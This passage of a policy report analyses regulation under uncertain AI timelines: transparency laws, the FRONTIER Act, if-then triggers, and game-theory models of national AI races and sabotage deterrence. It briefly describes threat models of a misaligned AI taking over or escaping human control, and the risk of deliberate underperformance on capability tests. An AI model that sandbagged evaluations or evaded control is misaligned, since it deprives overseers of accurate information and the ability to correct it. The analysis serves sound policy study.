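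In the debate over preemption, the CCIA, which lobbies for Google among others, based its $600 billion estimate on modest growth from AI by 2035, while Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, expects AGI before 2030. These forecasts come from different people, and the CCIA took its figure from an outside economic model, so they don't show that anyone at Google believes one date and tells Congress another.

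Proof of dishonesty would require the same person or company to give different dates for the same milestone to different audiences at about the same time. An executive who gives one date for the first AGI and a much later one for its effect on most jobs may be honest both times. If the statements were made a year apart, the speaker may have changed their mind.

The best evidence of what a company expects would come from documents in which errors would hurt it. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so a prospectus is more informative than an interview. Internal budgets would be even more informative, because a company that expected AGI in two years would be unlikely to plan its hiring and data centres around ordinary growth. A committee could ask the company to define the milestone it is predicting and give a probability for each year, then compare its testimony with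 these documents.

If a company called rules premature in 2025 and then called the same rules too late in 2027, without ever naming a date when they would have been timely, its objection probably never depended on the timeline. Lawmakers would learn about the company's motives from this, but they would still have to find out when powerful AI is likely to arrive.

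## The case for rules that do not depend on the date

Lawmakers may never get a reliable date for powerful AI, and some researchers think they should stop waiting for one. In their RAND review of forecasting, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of futures instead of planning around the most likely year. People who expect powerful AI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2045 could support the same rule, provided it is strong enough if powerful AI arrives early and not too burdensome if it arrives late.

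### The costs of preparing too little and too much

A common argument for acting early is that preparing too late would be a worse mistake than preparing too soon. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have done nothing, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If governments prepare in the 2020s and powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2050, they will mainly have paid early for testing facilities, skilled staff and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

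Sarma and colleagues think this leaves out real harms. Premature rules can favour large companies that can afford compliance, obstruct developers who publish their models openly, and hold back defensive uses of AI. People tend to underrate these harms because a disaster is obvious, while nobody can count the inventions researchers never attempted. The argument also sets no limit on safety measures, since anyone can defend one more by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

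A simple calculation can suggest how far such rules should go. Suppose a measure costs C and prevents damage worth B if powerful AI arrives early, but does nothing otherwise. If the probability of early arrival is p, the measure is worthwhile when p × B is greater than C. If B is 200, a testing agency that costs 1 is worthwhile at any probability above 0.5 percent, while a long pause that costs 60 needs a probability above 30 percent. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent would both support the agency, but only the second would support the pause. These numbers are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject expected-value arguments about events with no track record. But the case for the agency requires only agreement that the probability isn't tiny.

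Sarma and colleagues sort policies in a similar way. Some are useful under any timeline: technical expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international coordination. These should stay useful even if researchers replace today's methods. Other policies depend on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements are based on the assumption that powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on the assumption that it isn't. Officials who choose such a policy should state the assumption openly and plan to revisit it.

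The RAND review also links four common views to the policies that follow from them.

| View | Expected timeline | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods are enough if developers keep scaling them up | Late 2020s to early 2030s | Urgent investment in safety; preparation for rapid social change |
| Scaling helps, but developers also need some new designs | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Steady building of capacity; monitoring of key indicators |
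| Today's methods will hit fundamental limits | 2050s or later | Rules for narrow AI; investment in other approaches; care not to overprepare |
| Capabilities may advance fast, but the economy will adopt them slowly | No single date | Separate policies for capabilities and for economic effects; labour policy that reacts to events |

Each policy in the last column could be a serious mistake if one of the other views is right, so all four groups have reason to want better measurement of how well models handle unfamiliar tasks, how deeply businesses use AI, and how much AI research the systems do themselves.

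For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building a testing laboratory too early. Their advice to let labour policy follow observed effects has a limit, because governments need years to set up retraining programmes and benefits that workers can carry between jobs. Governments therefore have to build these in advance, even if they don't switch them on.

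### Transparency duties already in law

Of the rules that legislatures have enacted, transparency duties come closest to not depending on the date. They cost a large developer little if powerful AI is decades away, and they give officials early evidence if it is close. The main laws differ in whom they cover and how quickly companies must report.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must publish or report | How fast | Penalty |
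|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, serious incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and serious incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
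| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Safety disclosures to the state, and outside audits | Disclosure from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for the largest models also risk assessments and serious incidents | Incidents "without undue delay" | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

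The penalties differ much more than the duties. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue risks a fine of $1 million for a single violation in California, or 0.02 percent of its revenue, but up to $150 million in the EU. In California, reputation and the threat of lawsuits may matter more than the fine.

California's requirement that developers report on internal use is important if timelines are short. An AI system could speed up its developer's research for months before any customer sees it, so a law that applied only at release would miss the period that most worries people who expect rapid progress. The Hugging Face attack also came from agents that OpenAI was still testing.

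The disclosure these laws require doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous model. In California, a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, but it writes that framework itself, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Illinois's outside auditors should make false claims harder, but an audit that only compares a company's conduct with its own plan will not show whether the plan is good.

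### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal, H.R. 9925, tries to fix that weakness. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), federal oversight would begin when a developer trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

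The duties grow with the size of the company. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, report every three months on risks from internal use, and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow the framework. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

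The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. This definition would work equally well in 2028 and 2045. Judging benefits is harder, because two honest verifiers could value a possible cancer drug very differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

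Obernolte and Trahan offered developers one national standard in return for new federal duties. Their June draft would have frozen state laws about AI development for three years, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years. The draft therefore depended on a date, since Congress would have had to renew both the freeze and the duties around 2030. The July bill has no expiry date and preempts less state law. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for those who use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchases.

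The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing state laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. DLA Piper had drawn the same conclusion about the June draft in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Congress would therefore have replaced the only binding American frontier rules with federal ones that still had to be written.

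Trahan changed this on 19 November by publishing an outline with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in place. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Any version would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, because unfinished bills lapse in January.

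A floor requires someone to decide which law is stricter, a question that Broadband Breakfast lists as unresolved. For example, Doug Fiefia's failed Utah bill, HB 286, gave developers 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the federal 72 hours, but it also required some chatbot companies to publish a child protection plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Courts could compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole, with different results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also found that the June draft had changed the meaning of "critical safety incident" from the one in state laws, so even the deadlines may apply to different events.

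The duty to disclose AI-driven research may be the most valuable part of the redraft for settling disputes about timelines. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence is in companies' internal productivity figures and records of code changes. No company wants to be the only one to release these, because competitors could use them and regulators might react. A legal duty would apply to every large developer at once, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic depended on Anthropic's consent.

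### Conditional triggers

Disclosure can alert officials to a danger without settling what happens next. A conditional trigger settles this in advance by attaching a duty to a measurable event. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the idea in 2024 under the name "if-then commitments". If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release or further development until they are. For example, if a model could guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon, its developer would have to prevent both theft of the model and misuse by customers. Someone who doubts that AI will ever have this ability loses little by accepting the commitment.

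The condition can refer to computing power or to capability. Before a training run starts, developers know roughly how many operations it will take, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A capability test measures danger more directly, though developers can run it only once they have a model, and experts may disagree about what a score means.

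Computing thresholds and findings about a particular model's risk work best together. Under the FRONTIER Act, the threshold determines which developers must submit to checks, and a finding about a model's risk could lead the government to stop that model.

Whoever runs the tests needs to be independent of the company being tested. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems. Contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model to a public ranking, and the version it released was substantially different. Both companies benefited from high scores. If test scores triggered legal requirements, companies would have a reason to want low scores, so regulators would have to guard against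 deliberate underperformance as well as leaked questions.

The bill's licensed verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the government could revoke their licences if models they approved proved unsafe. However, they would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would protect a small new profession from ruinous claims, but it would also give verifiers one less reason to be careful.

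Tests also have to be frequent. Under the bill, verifiers would report at least every six months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, a model that exceeded a limit just after one report could handle tasks about 1.8 times as long by the next. With a doubling time of four months, they would be 2.8 times as long. Lawmakers can allow for this by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level. Verifiers would also have to send an extra report within seven days if they find that their earlier approval no longer holds.

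A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. Renewing a suspension would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

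This commitment is weaker than Karnofsky's because the secretary "may" act but doesn't have to. A secretary who cares most about the race with China could ignore every referral. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could probably no longer use the Defense Production Act for that purpose, which would close one possible route to a pause without a new statute.

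Giving the government less power appeals to people who distrust it. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reports that Anthropic was privately promoting a bill with stronger preemption and transparency than the FRONTIER Act but weaker enforcement. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted in the post, found the bill pretty reasonable but weaker, mainly in rulemaking and the emergency power to shut a model down. He added that those are the powers a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Thezvi thought the proposal gave up important state laws for too little enforcement. A more automatic trigger for regulation leaves less room for favouritism or neglect, but makes it more important to get the condition right years in advance.

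### The same trigger in 2028 and in 2045

Suppose Congress passes a law in March 2027 with one condition, taken from a list of warning signs in the RAND review. The condition is that an AI system can complete multi-week software projects without human help. Once independent testers confirm this for a model, its developer must protect it against theft by a foreign government and let outside evaluators examine it before the developer uses it in AI research. Until then, developers only have to report. A testing agency costs $100 million a year, the average the June draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

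If a model meets the condition in March 2028, the new duties start at once. By then the government has spent $100 million, and developers, knowing what the law would require, have had a year to improve their security. Without the law, Congress would not start writing rules until March 2028. If it took a year to pass them and gave companies three to 18 months to comply, they would take effect between June 2029 and September 2030. With the trigger, the duties start 15 to 30 months earlier, which could cover the whole period in which AI goes from automating software projects to automating research.

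If no model meets the condition until March 2045, the agency will have cost $1.8 billion before inflation, and developers will have filed reports for 18 years without having to delay a model. A licensing system that started in 2027 would have delayed every new frontier model in those years because of a danger that had not yet appeared. The stricter duties never apply if no model meets the condition.

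The trigger would work less well than this suggests in both 2028 and 2045. In 2028 the testers might still be hiring, and they might disagree about whether the model worked without help. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had such a wide range that a legal limit of twofold could have led to years of litigation. By 2045 the original tests would be useless. At the present rate of about two years per benchmark, the agency would have needed nine generations of tests in 18 years. Congress would also have to keep funding an agency that had never used its main power.

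### Where triggers fail

Sarma and colleagues warn against using their indicators to trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached the top of tests that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think experts can't specify thresholds well in advance, will argue about what a result means, and can't foresee the best response. They would use indicators to prompt officials to reassess.

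The history of one benchmark shows how a rule triggered by test scores could take effect too early. In 2020, researchers introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which human experts score about 90 percent. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. A cautious legislator might reasonably have set emergency restrictions to begin at 85 percent, and GPT-4 would have triggered them in 2023 with 86.4 percent. Few people today would think that GPT-4 needed such restrictions. Its score may also have been inflated, since it could guess missing answer options 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the test.

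The lack of reaction to earlier milestones is weaker evidence, because no law required a response and officials were free to ignore them. A reassessment without a deadline or a duty to act would be just as easy to ignore. A workable compromise is to make a few narrow responses automatic, such as extra testing and security, and leave decisions about stopping development to officials.

Computing thresholds fail in the opposite direction, by missing dangerous models trained with little computing power. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because its regulator must consider better algorithms when reviewing the threshold of 10^26 operations but may only raise it. A thousandfold improvement in training methods by 2045 would let a developer match a model at the threshold with only 10^23 operations. The bill's spending thresholds would still leave most of its duties with the largest companies,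 but a small developer below 10^26 would have none. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, presents this focus on "the handful of companies" at the frontier as a strength. The focus is sensible while only those companies can build dangerous models.

Companies can also withdraw a voluntary commitment before its condition is met, as Anthropic did with its 2023 pledge to pause. That pledge was the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known example of an if-then commitment. The third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies mainly on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. It makes any pause depend on Anthropic's lead over its competitors as well as on the danger of its model, which was in effect the only condition before.

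Existing transparency laws would not have prevented this. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer rewrite its safety framework, as long as the new version met the federal minimum and the developer published a justification within 30 days. The pledge to pause lasted about two and a half years, during which the pressure to keep up with competitors grew. A statutory trigger is harder to remove, but if it were not met until 2045, any of nine Congresses could weaken it first.

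The case fails most seriously for the earliest dates. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest timelines many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time, which they treat as a reason to hurry and to prioritize what governments can do quickly. They also write that it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030, but it makes a large difference for legislation. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in December 2027, the regulator would have until June 2028 to write the main rules. Even if it licensed the first verifier that month, the largest developers could wait until June 2029 to hire one. The bill would therefore have much of its intended effect if powerful AI arrived in 2030, but very little if it arrived in 2027.

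The emergency power is an exception, because the secretary could use it before publishing any testing methods. Voluntary testing is another exception. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's report on the June draft. If it had the staff and the companies agreed, it could test more models before Congress passes anything.

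## The added premises that turn a short timeline into restraint or racing

Testing and disclosure are useful on any timeline, but they don't settle whether the United States should slow frontier development or speed it up. Someone who is sure that powerful AI will arrive in 2028 still needs other premises to choose between the two. Most arguments for either choice rely on some of these six premises.

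| Premise | Pushes towards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The first country to build powerful AI gains a decisive strategic advantage | Racing, mostly | Losing could mean foreign domination |
| The rival is racing | Racing | Restraint would let the rival win |
| The rival's choice doesn't depend on what the United States does | Racing | American restraint could not produce Chinese restraint |
| Rushing raises the risk of catastrophe | Restraint | The winner might lose control of its own system, or start a war |
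| Extra time lowers that risk | Restraint | A delay would make AI safer and not only later |
| Rules cost more of the lead than the country can spare | Racing without those rules | Even a useful rule could let the rival get ahead |

A person can believe that rushing raises the risk without believing that extra time lowers it, or the reverse. For example, a race might bring two nuclear powers closer to war, while an extra year of research might teach little about controlling AI. Someone who believes both parts of this example should want to avoid a race but has no reason to want a long pause.

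The premise of a decisive advantage can support either racing or restraint. It makes losing much worse, which is a reason to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it also makes racing more dangerous. If the winner could dominate everyone, a country that was falling behind would have a strong reason to attack first, and both sides would have a reason to neglect safety.

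Advocates of racing seldom state a seventh premise, that it would be good for the United States to hold such power. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the argument assumes this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, partly because an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

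### Four assumptions and four sets of payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't has a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Another country is racing, or probably will.

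Only the first premise is about the timeline. They accept all four while describing the dangers of a race, then question the second and fourth. They ask whether racing serves a country's own interest, a lower standard than whether racing is good for the world.

They then treat the choice as a game between two countries, each of which either races or holds back. Each outcome has a payoff, and higher numbers are better. They change the payoffs three times during their argument. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

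| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A joint race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Race advocates see AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is strictly dominant, meaning each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the rival holds back, racing gives a payoff of 4 and holding back gives 3. If the rival races, racing gives 2 and holding back gives 0. A 2026 essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, disputes this common form of the argument that "if we don't build it, they will".

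Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1 because they see five routes to catastrophe. A misaligned AI could take over, a small group could use an obedient one to seize power, or a rival could start a preventive war. Smaller disruptions could also add up to collapse, or people could gradually hand control to AI systems because competition rewards it. Solving alignment would remove only the first of these dangers. Racing is still strictly dominant with the lower payoff, because 1 is better than the 0 a side gets if it holds back while the other races.

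They next lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it now equals holding back if the rival holds back and beats it if the rival races. A country with even a slight doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore race.

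Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore also requires either that restraint make the rival less likely to race or that joint restraint be worth more than winning alone. They argue for both. For the second, they raise the payoff of joint restraint to 5, which turns the game into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, and a hunter who doesn't trust the other to wait will go after a hare instead. Neither country would then race if it trusted the other not to. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

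The rise from 3 to 5 is the most doubtful step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base it on the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, such as joint safety research. A country that slowed its own companies without an agreement might not get those benefits, so the extra 2 may be a better reason to negotiate than to hold back alone.

### How much influence restraint would need

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a rival is "substantially less likely" to race against a country that holds back. Racing convinces the rival that it has to race too, while a country that holds back can still offer agreements or threaten penalties. But they don't estimate the size of the effect or take a position on what to do if the rival is certain to race.

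A short calculation, not in their paper, shows roughly how large the effect would have to be. Let p be the probability that China races if the United States holds back, and q the probability that China races if the United States races. With the payoffs in which winning is worth less (3, 3, 1, 0), holding back gives the United States 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races, for an average of 3(1 − p). Racing gives 3 if China holds back and 1 if China races, for an average of 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q. Holding back is better when 3 − 3p is greater than 3 − 2q, that is, when p is below 2q/3.

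| Version | Holding back is better if | Limit on p when q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Race advocates' view | p < (2q − 1)/3 | 0.27 |
| A joint race is more dangerous | p < q − 1/3 | 0.57 |
| Winning is also worth less | p < 2q/3 | 0.60 |
| Cooperation also brings gains | p < (2 + 2q)/5 | 0.76 |

If the United States races, suppose China is 90 percent likely to race too. American restraint would then be the better choice only if it cut that chance to below 60 percent when winning is worth less, or to below 27 percent on the race advocates' view. Without gains from cooperation, restraint is better only if it makes China less likely to race. With gains from cooperation, restraint can be better even if it doesn't influence China, as long as China is less than two thirds likely to race.

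Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank outcomes, but the calculation uses them as amounts. The exact limits therefore matter less than how they compare.

How much the United States can influence China also depends on how China's leaders see the payoffs. If they had the race advocates' payoffs, they would race whatever the United States did, and p and q would both be 1. A rival that is behind might do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation called Subversion, in which the leading country pauses for fear of catastrophe and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. With the values used in the paper, the country behind would also race against a leader that raced, so p and q would again both be 1. Whether China is racing now, and why, therefore matters at least as much as any of these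 payoffs.

All four sets of payoffs assume that a joint race is better than holding back alone, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than domination by an adversary. If a joint race were worth −1 and the other payoffs stayed at 3, 3 and 0, the United States should hold back even if it were certain that China would race. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish country. Governments might disagree. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

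### Where the timeline comes in

None of these payoffs includes a date, so a forecast that powerful AI will arrive in 2028 can affect the choice only by changing the payoffs or the two probabilities, and it can change them in opposite directions.

Suppose two officials believe the 2028 forecast. One thinks that so little time makes a small lead decisive and rules out an agreement. She accepts the race advocates' payoffs, so restraint is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a Chinese race from 90 percent to below 27 percent. The other thinks two years is too short to learn how to control such a system, so a joint race would be as bad as losing, and its payoff falls from 1 to 0. If he also thinks that winning alone is worth no more than joint restraint, he should choose restraint whenever it makes China even slightly less likely to race.

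The forecast can also affect what Chinese leaders believe. If they expect superintelligence soon, they may race no matter what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without concrete evidence are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which could make them careless about rogue AI but also less likely to start a war over it.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a short timeline can encourage racing in another way. Two countries choose between a complete pause and a race that carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. Each country has some degree of confidence that superintelligence is possible, and weighs the harm of losing control of it against the value of winning safely. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, the model's formulas imply the following.

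| Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible | A joint pause is stable if losing control costs at least | A country pauses even against a racing rival if it costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| Higher (0.2 on the model's scale) | 0.8 times the value of a safe win | 2.2 times |
| Lower (0.1) | 1.6 times | 8.9 times |

In the model, the more certain both governments are that they can build superintelligence, the worse a catastrophe has to be before they pause. People with short timelines usually have this confidence. But extinction could plausibly be more than nine times as bad for a country as winning would be good, and then pausing is the better choice in every case in the model. Both results come from an unreviewed preprint and would change if the 15 percent figure did.

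Modellers can also include the timeline directly. According to Roussel and colleagues, the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, takes into account what states believe about when AGI will arrive. Even there, the date affects states' choices through their beliefs, so a government acts on a mistaken forecast just as it would on a correct one.

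### Why careful competitors still cut safety

Believing that rushing raises the risk doesn't by itself stop anyone from rushing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.

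The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But with n equal teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning without the cut, and if it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), which is a Nash equilibrium because no team gains by changing its safety level on its own. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete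 safety.

With μ = 1, two teams with the maximum enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. The model's main result is that competitors who lose everything in a disaster still accept a large risk of one, because a cautious team may only let a less cautious one win.

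If two maximally hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent. The leading team cuts its safety until the second team no longer gains by trying to catch up, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, it would choose a safety level of only 0.25. A larger lead lets the winner be more careful, which fits Aschenbrenner's case for a United States lead that could be used partly for safety. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that a government would use it that way, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

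The model is more useful for showing what makes a race dangerous than for predicting how dangerous it will be. The premise of a decisive advantage raises e towards 1, so a speech that describes defeat as enslavement makes a race riskier even if the speaker exaggerates. Trust between countries lowers e, and joint projects usually help by reducing the number of teams. The result on information is a weak argument against making companies disclose their progress, because it assumes that the teams can't make agreements, and agreements depend on being able to check what others are doing. The model also assumes that cutting safety speeds up development and makes it more dangerous, so it isn't evidence for either claim.

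Companies behave similarly in later models. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and release AGI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Warnings alone wouldn't stop such firms, because they already know the danger. The two papers consider ways to change the incentives, including liability for harm, sharing the winner's profits, mergers, and devices that commit a firm to its promises.

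### Whether being first would be decisive

Aschenbrenner expects a decisive advantage because superintelligence could turn a lead of months into an enormous military gap. Rendall and colleagues quote researchers at Forethought who also think a decade is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress if nobody slows AI development.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that people imagine a single threshold, beyond which a country dominates everyone who hasn't reached it. Progress may be more gradual. If AI passes through numbered levels of capability, level 30 might be decisive against a rival at level 15 but not against one at level 29. Suppose a six-month lead is worth three levels at the present pace. Research would have to go five times faster for the same lead to be worth 15 levels. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. The rival would also speed up when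 it reached the same level, so the leader would have to use its advantage within months or find a way to keep it.

Theft is one of several other things that could prevent this. Companies currently can't stop a determined state from stealing a model. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, whose top level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. They think reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. But a thief still needs chips and skilled staff to run and improve a stolen model, so theft could erase a lead in methods much more easily than a lead in computing power.

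Armed forces may also be slow to benefit from AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, as evidence that AI probably won't bring military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on large numbers of weapons, such as drones, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software. A country with a six-month window might design a better drone but not have time to build enough of them. This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which don't need factories.

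Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for the leader. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, because nobody can say what a superintelligence could invent. They also warn that a false belief in a first strike could be dangerous, since a country that fears for its missiles may launch them early in a crisis.

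History offers some support for the sceptics. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted. These cases show that ruling a country from outside is hard. They are weaker evidence that disarming a country or forcing it to accept terms is hard, and either might be enough to call an advantage decisive.

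Rapid self-improvement is the best reason to expect a decisive advantage, but it is also the process most likely to leave nobody in control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can have a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI. The faster the systems improve one another, the less time people have to check them. The argument for racing therefore holds only if AI improves fast enough to defeat the rival but stays controllable enough for the winner to use.

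A lead of a few months seems unlikely to be decisive unless AI research speeds up much more than METR has measured. That possibility is still serious, because an AI able to speed up research that much might also help its owner with security and weapons production. If the advantage is large but not decisive, the winner gains bargaining power and the loser has time to catch up. Losing, and therefore slowing down, would then be much less frightening. Mateusz notes that the result becomes less certain the longer the effort takes, because chance events have more time to change who gets there first.

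### Deterrence by sabotage

The possibility of a decisive advantage could also persuade countries to stop one another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that the major powers rely on mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutually assured destruction, the idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, no country would try to build superintelligence because each would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and use missiles against data centres as a last resort.

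The argument for MAIM shares the main premise of the race argument but has the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, other countries have a strong reason to prevent it, and a race would provoke the attack it was meant to make unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some value in MAIM because it would slow both sides and give researchers more time, but they do not endorse it and list several ways it could fail.

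- AI companies will improve their defences against hacking and sabotage, perhaps with AI's help. Missile strikes might then be the only credible threat left.
- A government could mistake an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project and attack it.
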